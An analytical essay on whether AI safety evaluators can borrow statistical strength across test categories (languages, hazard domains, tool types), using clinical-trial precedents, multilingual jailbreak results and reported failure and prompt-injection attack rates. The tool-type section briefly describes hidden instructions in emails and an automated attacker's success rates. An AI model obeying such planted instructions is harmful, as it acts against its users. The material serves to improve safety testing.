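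A company needs the agency's agreement to drop that calibration. It then reports, among other things, how often a declaration of success would be correct under a given prior, which corresponds to one minus the false discovery rate. The FDA wants these calculations for a range of plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, as well as simulations in which the treatment doesn't work in the new population. It also expects a strong justification that considers whether a trial without borrowing would be feasible. Companies have proposed such priors mostly for children and for rare diseases. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated gut infections, based on a phase 3 trial whose main analysis borrowed data from an earlier phase 2 trial.

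The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards, is more cautious. Its draft guideline on trials that change course after interim results, published by the FDA as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), calls control of false positive conclusions essential and applies that principle to Bayesian trials too. Under the draft, a company that wants to borrow data should simulate the chance of a false positive under various degrees of conflict between old and new data. It should also discuss the maximum amount of borrowing and the results that would lead it to stop borrowing, and analyse the new data alone. The draft doesn't set a numerical cap for when the data conflict.

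Regulators haven't settled the matter. A footnote to the E20 draft calls its Bayesian section "not fully harmonized", and EMA, the European regulator, asks for more examples of suitable uses on its page about the draft, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, a summary of the June 2026 assembly, lists a guideline on good clinical practice, not E20, as the final text adopted there.

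Both drafts assume that an outside agency examines the prior before the trial. An AI developer that tests its own system would have to arrange such a review.

### When extra false passes are worth the cost

With a credible prior, accepting some extra false passes can reduce the total harm from wrong verdicts. Suppose holding back a safe category does one unit of harm and passing an unsafe one does ten. In the suite with 100 categories, the expected harm under the zero-failure rule is then 27.7 units. Allowing one failure lowers it to 21.6, because 20 more safe categories pass and only 1.4 more unsafe ones do.

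Allowing two failures raises the loss to 41.4, even though the false discovery rate stays below 5%. Among categories with exactly two failures, safe ones outnumber unsafe ones by only 1.3 to 1, so passing them makes sense only if a wrong pass is less than 1.3 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Few people would accept that ratio for a safety test. An evaluator who wants to minimise expected loss should therefore use the local false discovery rate.

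The advantage disappears if the prior is wrong. If half the categories were unsafe instead of a tenth, allowing one failure would result in a loss of 93.7 units, compared with 34.2 for the zero-failure rule. The evaluator might not notice the error in a small suite, where a few lucky results can make the unsafe share look much lower than it is.

Categories also differ in how severe their harms are, but the false discovery rate gives every wrong pass the same weight. Wrongly passing a category for rude language might be about as bad as wrongly holding it back. For help with weapons, a wrong pass could be 1,000 times as bad, so passing that category would require odds of more than 1,000 to 1 that it's safe. Among categories with no failures in 30 trials, safe ones outnumber unsafe ones by only 157 to 1. The weapons category would therefore need more trials of its own, whatever the results in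 the other 99 categories.

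## Are languages, hazard domains and tool types similar enough to borrow from?

Evaluators can borrow between some categories, but rarely across a whole suite. Languages look fairly alike once an evaluator separates English and other well-supported languages from the rest, though the evidence is thin. Hazard domains and tool types differ for reasons that an evaluator knows before testing, and a model can fail ten times as often in one domain as in neighbouring ones. Borrowing can go wrong even between similar categories, because suites reuse the same prompts in every language or because the developer chooses which categories are used to estimate the prior.

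### A judgement made before the results

Categories can be exchangeable even if their true failure rates differ widely, as long as the evaluator has no reason before testing to expect the worst result in a particular category. An evaluator who expects more failures in Telugu than in English can't treat the two languages as exchangeable, even if their rates turn out to be equal.

A bad result in one category therefore doesn't refute exchangeability, since a hierarchical model allows for an occasional bad category. The model is wrong when it leaves out something relevant that the evaluator already knew. If the evaluator expects weak safeguards in Telugu but builds the prior from English, French and Japanese, the estimated failure rate for Telugu will probably be too low.

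### Grouping categories by what is known about them

An evaluator who knows why categories differ can build that reason into the model. If safeguards depend on how much text exists in a language, the evaluator can treat languages as exchangeable within the well-supported group and within the low-resource group, but not across the two. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability. The regression version of empirical Bayes can account for several such features at once. Luettgau and colleagues build a similar structure into their software by nesting test items in subdomains and subdomains in domains.

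Whether a language passes a safety test can depend on which other languages it borrows from. Suppose a model fails 2 of 30 trials in Swahili, 2 of 240 across eight well-supported languages, and 6 of 90 across three other low-resource languages. The evaluator gives the prior the weight of 50 trials and passes a language if the posterior probability that its failure rate is below 10% is at least 95%. With a prior centred on the pooled failure rate of all eleven other languages, the estimated failure rate for Swahili is 4.0% and the probability is 98.5%, so it passes. With a prior centred on the pooled rate of only the three low-resource languages, the estimate is 6.7% and the probability is 88%, so it doesn't pass.

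The better prior is based on much less data. The low-resource languages had 6 failures in 90 trials, an average of 6.7% with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The spread within the group is even harder to estimate. If the true failure rates in a group varied exactly as much as sampling noise does, the normal version of empirical Bayes would estimate a spread of zero 11% of the time with eleven categories, 39% with three and 52% with two. The example therefore uses a prior whose strength the evaluator chose by hand.

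Turner, Turkova and colleagues (2022), in *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials*, faced the extreme case of two groups. They planned the analysis of an HIV trial with 707 older children and only 85 younger ones. They could name several reasons why the treatment might work differently in the younger group, such as other drug formulations and less reliable dosing by carers. Two groups can't reveal how much groups differ in general, so they asked thirteen specialists before the results for the older children were available. In their model, the weight on the older children's data is

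[1/(σ₀² + σ_δ²)] / [1/σ₁² + 1/(σ₀² + σ_δ²)]

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard errors for the older and younger children, and σ_δ is how much the true effects might differ. If σ_δ is zero, the analysis pools everyone, and the older children get about 90% of the weight. The specialists typically chose a weight of 78%, which makes the 707 older children count as about 301. Predicted power for the younger group rose from 20% to 84%.

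That gain depends on the specialists being right, and most of them were investigators in the same trial. Turner and colleagues also centred the prior for the difference on zero, because they wanted opinion to set the weight without moving the estimate. Centring on zero would be too generous for a language with a known weakness, so the evaluator should move the centre of the prior as well as reduce its weight.

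The evaluator also has to choose the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can always find a feature that puts a bad category in its own group, which keeps it out of the other categories' prior, or one that groups it with safe categories.

### Languages

The best-known cause of differences between languages is the amount of training data. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes safety training as weakest in lower-resource languages. Mustafa and Wu cite one benchmark on which safety scores are 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili, and another on which models give harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

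But the amount of data is an imperfect guide. In the safety institutes' joint exercise on languages, Vij and colleagues found that Mandarin and Japanese also lagged behind English. On privacy, however, English responses were acceptable less often than those in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within one harm category. A regression fitted to one model could therefore give poor predictions for another.

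The gap between languages may be closing in the strongest models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* scores Claude Fable 5.2's capability at 99.2% relative to English in both Bengali and Swahili, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's at 95.4% in Bengali. Similar capability doesn't guarantee equal safeguards, however. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal safety differences across seven languages. All seven are widely spoken, so this result is good evidence for borrowing data between French and Korean but hardly any for borrowing between French and Yoruba.

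Independent results for the newest models are scarce. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no joint exercise more recent than July 2025, and the exercise on languages tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which are far behind current models.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, responded to the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, 5 in Tagalog, 7 each in Hindi and Yoruba, and 8 each in Swahili and Bengali.

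A new calculation from these counts takes the observed variance between the six failure rates and subtracts the variance that binomial noise would produce. This leaves a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points around an average failure rate of 7.8%. The homogeneity test from the basket trials would not detect this spread (p = 0.12). The estimated spread falls to zero when English is excluded, so English differs from the other five languages, which look interchangeable.

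Gaikwad's test compares English with the other five languages combined and gives p = 0.0013. It treats the 35 unsafe answers as independent, although they could come from as few as ten requests. A more cautious comparison uses only English and Bengali. Eight requests produced unsafe answers in Bengali and safe ones in English, and none did the reverse. If the two languages were equally safe, that would happen 0.4% of the time, or at most 2% after allowing for Bengali having been picked from five languages. The difference is probably real for this model and this grader.

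It is less certain that the other five languages are similar. Even if their true failure rates varied as much as sampling noise, the estimated spread across five languages would be zero about a quarter of the time. The counts are also unusually close together, possibly because the languages share requests. Independent trials would produce counts this close by chance only 8% of the time.

Differences in measurement can look like differences in safety, or hide real ones. Vij and colleagues found that the AI judge's verdicts differed from those of human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. In one case, the same story about illegal weapons got different verdicts depending on whether the hero had a Western or an Afghan name. Gaikwad also used a small AI model as the grader, and no Yoruba speaker checked its verdicts.

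A weak command of a language can also make a model look safe. Vij and colleagues describe a French prompt that asked for a forbidden answer hidden in a cipher. The model decoded the cipher wrongly, so its reply counted as acceptable. Gaikwad dropped the requests for copyrighted lyrics because the model couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics even when it didn't refuse. A failure rate that is low because of weak language skills isn't evidence about safeguards in other languages, and it may rise when the next model is more fluent.

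Sometimes a category doesn't measure the language in its name. One of the two models that Vij and colleagues tested replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts, and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing language and culture both separately and together, because a model can behave safely in a plain language test but fail when a request relies on local idioms or social norms. An evaluator who borrows between languages would therefore want to record at least the amount of training data, the judge's accuracy and the language of the replies, though twelve categories are hardly enough to estimate the effects of all three.

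### Hazard domains

Developers train models against some harms more than others, write different policies for each, and add filters where they consider the danger greatest. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, has looser ones. An evaluator who tests the public version therefore has a strong reason to expect different failure rates for weapons and for, say, election fraud.

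Anthropic tested harmful requests with those additional safeguards switched off and published separate rates for four areas. The table shows the results from tests run without a system prompt, converted to failure rates.

| Area | Failure rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 0.10% | ± 0.15 |
| Election integrity | 0.33% | ± 0.66 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.70% | ± 0.34 |
| Disordered eating | 4.31% | ± 0.96 |

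In a new calculation that treats these margins as 95% intervals, the spread beyond sampling noise is 2.0 percentage points, or 0.2 without disordered eating. The rate for disordered eating is almost seven standard errors above the rate for self-harm, the next worst area, so chance can't explain the gap. A prior built from the other three areas would have a mean of about 0.4%, less than a tenth of the observed rate for disordered eating. That prior wouldn't lead to a wrong pass with a threshold of 10%, but it could with a threshold of 2%, because disordered eating would then be the only unsafe area of the four.

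These four areas probably understate the spread. Across all 16 policy areas, the model failed on 5.33% of requests, more than in any of the four, so at least one other area must be worse than average. It is most likely illegal substances, which Anthropic names as the main reason the model did worse than its predecessor. The model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders deliberately counted such answers as failures. A high failure rate can come from strict grading as well as weak safeguards, and an evaluator who compares areas needs to know which.

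An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a much larger exception. According to *Section 8*, it failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal substances, compared with 2.16% overall. If that area made up a sixteenth of the requests, the others averaged at most 0.6%. An exception this large is easy to catch. A category with a 25% failure rate has a 0.02% chance of showing no failures in 30 trials, and even the Bayesian rule that allows three failures would pass it less than 4% of the time. Borrowing is more dangerous with a moderate exception just above the threshold, because in a small sample it can look like the other categories.

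Anthropic had only just added illegal substances to its tests when it evaluated Mythos Preview. A new category may need a less favourable prior than one the developer has tested, and trained against, for years. But newness can't fully explain Mythos Preview's higher failure rate, because the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed on less than 5% of the same kind of request. That comparison also weakens the case for predicting a category's failure rate from its result in the last release.

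How similar the areas are also depends on the product. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5.1's failure rate for disordered eating drops to 0.57%, and the spread between the four areas falls from 2.0 to about 0.3 percentage points. An evaluator therefore can't use the bare model's spread as an estimate for the app, or the reverse.

Anthropic reports appropriate behaviour in 60% of longer conversations about self-harm, 84% about child safety and 90% about elections, again without a system prompt. But it grades each area with its own rubric and warns readers not to compare these scores between areas. If "failure" means something different in each category, an evaluator cannot usefully estimate a common distribution for the rates.

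### Tool types

An agent's tools determine what it can damage and who can influence it. A tool that only reads a public database has few permissions. An email tool exposes the agent to text from strangers, who can hide instructions in a message. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. Tools also differ in whether someone can undo a mistake, which is easier with a draft email than with a bank transfer. An evaluator has reason to expect different failure rates from tools that differ in permissions and exposure. Irreversibility is mainly a reason to set a stricter threshold, and a prior can't make up for a threshold that is too loose.

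Anthropic published results from two tests of whether its models refuse malicious tasks, each with a different set of tools. One test gave a coding agent 61 prompts ten times each, and the other gave an agent 112 tasks on a computer with a screen and a command line. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse.

| Model | Coding agent | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 14.3% |
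| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | 6.3% |

Computer use looks riskier for three of the models and safer for Opus 5. In a new calculation, the spread between the two tool types for Mythos 5.1 is zero if the ten runs of each coding prompt always agree, and 2.1 percentage points if they are independent. For Opus 5, it is between 6 and 7 points, in the opposite direction. With only two categories, an evaluator can't tell which is the exception, and the other three models' results would have predicted the wrong direction for Opus 5. An evaluator also can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tools, because the tests cover different harms. The coding prompts include malware and attacks on websites, while the computer tasks include surveillance and the spread of harmful content.

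Results on hidden instructions vary even more with the test. On a fixed collection of known attacks, the chance that an attacker would succeed against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. The security company Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios, but in only 2 of 14 computer-use scenarios. The weakest category therefore changed from computer use on the first test to coding, by a wide margin, on the second.

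Anthropic's explanation shows that test categories under one product name can measure different models. When a filter flags a potentially dangerous cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the trained attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. An evaluator who used the coding results in a prior for Fable 5.1's other tools would therefore be borrowing mostly from Opus 4.8.

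### Is there one underlying level of safety?

Borrowing between hazards would make more sense if each model had a general level of safety that showed up in every test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, looked for such a trait in the results of up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. Item response theory comes from the analysis of school and psychological tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the difficulty of each question. Here the models are the test-takers, and the probability of the response that a benchmark rewards is

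1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

The model's ability is s, and the question's difficulty is b. Difficulty is the ability at which a model succeeds half the time. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then analysed how these abilities varied together across the 134 models with complete results.

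One common factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The three factors were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm and 0.01 with truthfulness.

These correlations limit how well one result can predict another. If two abilities have correlation r, knowing one leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance in the other unexplained. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89, so each leaves about 21% of the variance in the other unexplained. Refusal strictness leaves 58% of the variance in contextual harm unexplained, and practically all of the variance in truthfulness. An evaluator could learn a good deal about one refusal test from another, but a pooled prior for every kind of harm would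 combine results that are largely unrelated.

A good result on one test can predict a bad result on another. OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, has correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with the two refusal tests. A model that refuses everything would excel on HarmBench and fail OR-Bench-Hard. Shrinking these two results towards a common average would move at least one of them the wrong way.

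The names of the benchmarks are a poor guide to which ones belong together. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test refusal of harmful requests, but neither belongs to the refusal factor. The factors match the scoring methods, so some of the apparent structure may come from the graders. Language models score all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, simple text matching scores both in the contextual harm factor, and other trained scoring programs score both in the truthfulness factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the factor names as descriptions of the data, not as proven traits, and they couldn't clearly decide between two factors and three.

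Correlated results across models also don't imply that a single model fails at similar rates across categories. A model can rank among the safest on two benchmarks and still fail ten times as often on the one with harder questions. To use these correlations, an evaluator needs results from many other models to estimate how hard each category usually is and how the new model compares. This could give better predictions than averaging the new model's results in other categories, but it requires the new model to resemble the old ones, which is least certain when it has new abilities or safeguards.

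Another kind of borrowing uses the same data to estimate each question's difficulty from other models' results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this method to choose the most informative questions for each new model. With ten questions, they estimated full scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random questions. With 25 questions, the advantage fell to 4% to 21%. With 50, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. A category with 30 trials would therefore gain little. The study also measured average error across models, which doesn't show how often an unsafe model would pass.

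Consistent with this, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as targeting varied kinds of harm with no single competence behind them. It therefore considers it ill-defined to validate one safety benchmark against another.

### When every language gets the same prompts

Evaluators usually write prompts in one language and translate them. Vij and colleagues used a set of 699 prompts in the exercise on languages, although they tested some languages on only part of the set. Sharing prompts makes comparisons between languages more precise, as it does for comparisons between releases. But it also makes the results for different languages dependent, so the other languages supply less information than their number of trials suggests.

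Suppose eleven languages share the same 30 prompts, and the outcomes for one prompt in any two languages have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average failure rate is then larger than with independent prompts by the factor

1 + (11 − 1) × 0.3 = 4

The 330 trials give as much information about the average as 83 independent trials. Writing more prompts would help, but translating the same prompts into more languages would add almost no information.

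A leave-one-out prior excludes the category's own responses, but it doesn't solve the problem because the other languages were tested on the same prompts. If the 30 prompts happen to be easy, Korean shows few failures and so do the eleven languages that supply its prior. In the extreme case, each prompt fails in every language or in none. If the true failure rate is 10%, all twelve languages then show no failures in 4.2% of evaluations. An evaluator who treated the 360 trials as independent would calculate that probability as less than one in 10 quadrillion. The separate tests keep their false-pass rate of 4.2% per language, because each uses the 30 prompts only once. But the FAB test loses its guarantee, which requires the prior to be independent of the category's own result.

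Shared prompts have one legitimate use in a test of a single category. Suppose thousands of earlier prompts have established the failure rate in English. If the 30 new prompts produce fewer English failures than expected, they are probably easier than usual, and the evaluator can adjust the Korean failure rate upward. With a correlation of 0.5 between English and Korean outcomes, this removes at most a quarter of the sampling variance. The adjustment has no effect if the system never fails in English, as in Gaikwad's data.

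The simplest way to avoid the dependence is to draw a separate random set of prompts for each language. Twelve languages would then need 360 original prompts instead of 30, which would take experts more time to write. The number of translations would stay at 330, since each prompt outside the original language needs translating only once. Native speakers could also write the prompts directly, which would avoid the problems of literal translation. Vij and colleagues found literal translation insufficient, partly because English names left in the text produced mixed-language prompts. Natively written prompts may differ in difficulty, though, so the evaluator would need common rules for what counts as a suitable prompt.

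Results from different categories can be linked even when the prompts are separate. A faulty grader can make the same mistake in several languages, so the evaluator should check the grader's accuracy in each language.

### Who chooses the categories?

A prior estimated from a suite depends on which categories the suite contains. Suppose one category has 3 failures in 30 trials and the other eleven have 22 in 330 combined. With a prior worth 50 trials and centred on the others' average, the posterior probability that the category's failure rate is below 10% is 78%, so it doesn't pass a rule that requires 95%. The developer then adds twenty categories of requests that every current model refuses, with 30 trials and no failures in each. The average of the other categories falls from 6.7% to 2.4%, the probability rises to 95.4%, and the category passes with the same 3 failures in 30 trials.

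Estimating the prior's strength from the data sometimes limits the damage, because a block of perfect results makes the categories look more varied, which weakens the prior. But this defence is unreliable, because a few more perfect results won't look unusual if the original categories already have mostly perfect results.

A developer can also change the results without running new trials. If every category counts equally towards the prior, splitting one safe domain into ten gives it ten times the influence. Merging an unsafe domain with a safe one can hide the unsafe one altogether. Developers also regroup categories for good reasons. Anthropic used to test self-harm and disordered eating together, and *Section 8* reports that it separated them for Mythos Preview. In later results, Fable 5.1 failed six times as often on disordered eating as on self-harm. A combined category with equal numbers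 of requests from each would have shown a failure rate of 2.5%, which isn't close to the rate for either.

Even an honest suite samples hazards selectively. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed test only known risks that the designers had defined in advance, and only 34% state which risks they cover or leave out. Developers have had time to train against well-known risks, so a prior from those categories is likely to be too favourable for a newly discovered one, for the same reason that results in English are a poor guide to results in Yoruba. Gaikwad recommends that every benchmark state which languages, jurisdictions and uses it doesn't represent. An evaluator could use such a statement to decide which categories shouldn't borrow data from others.

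Fixing the suite and the prior in advance prevents most of this manipulation. Before anyone tests the release, the evaluator should publish the list of categories, the number of trials in each, the features that define groups, and the method for setting the prior's centre and strength. A category added later can be tested separately, without contributing to the other categories' priors until the next release.

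Turner and colleagues wrote their trial's statistical plan before they interviewed the specialists, and they included a rule in case the specialists disagreed. The analysis that borrows from older children would be the main one only if at least 80% of the specialists chose weights within a range of 30 percentage points.

Setting the plan before the official evaluation begins may not stop an AI developer from choosing a favourable suite, because a developer that has tested the model throughout training already knows which categories are easy. Someone without access to those internal results should choose the suite, or the developer should commit to it before training the model.
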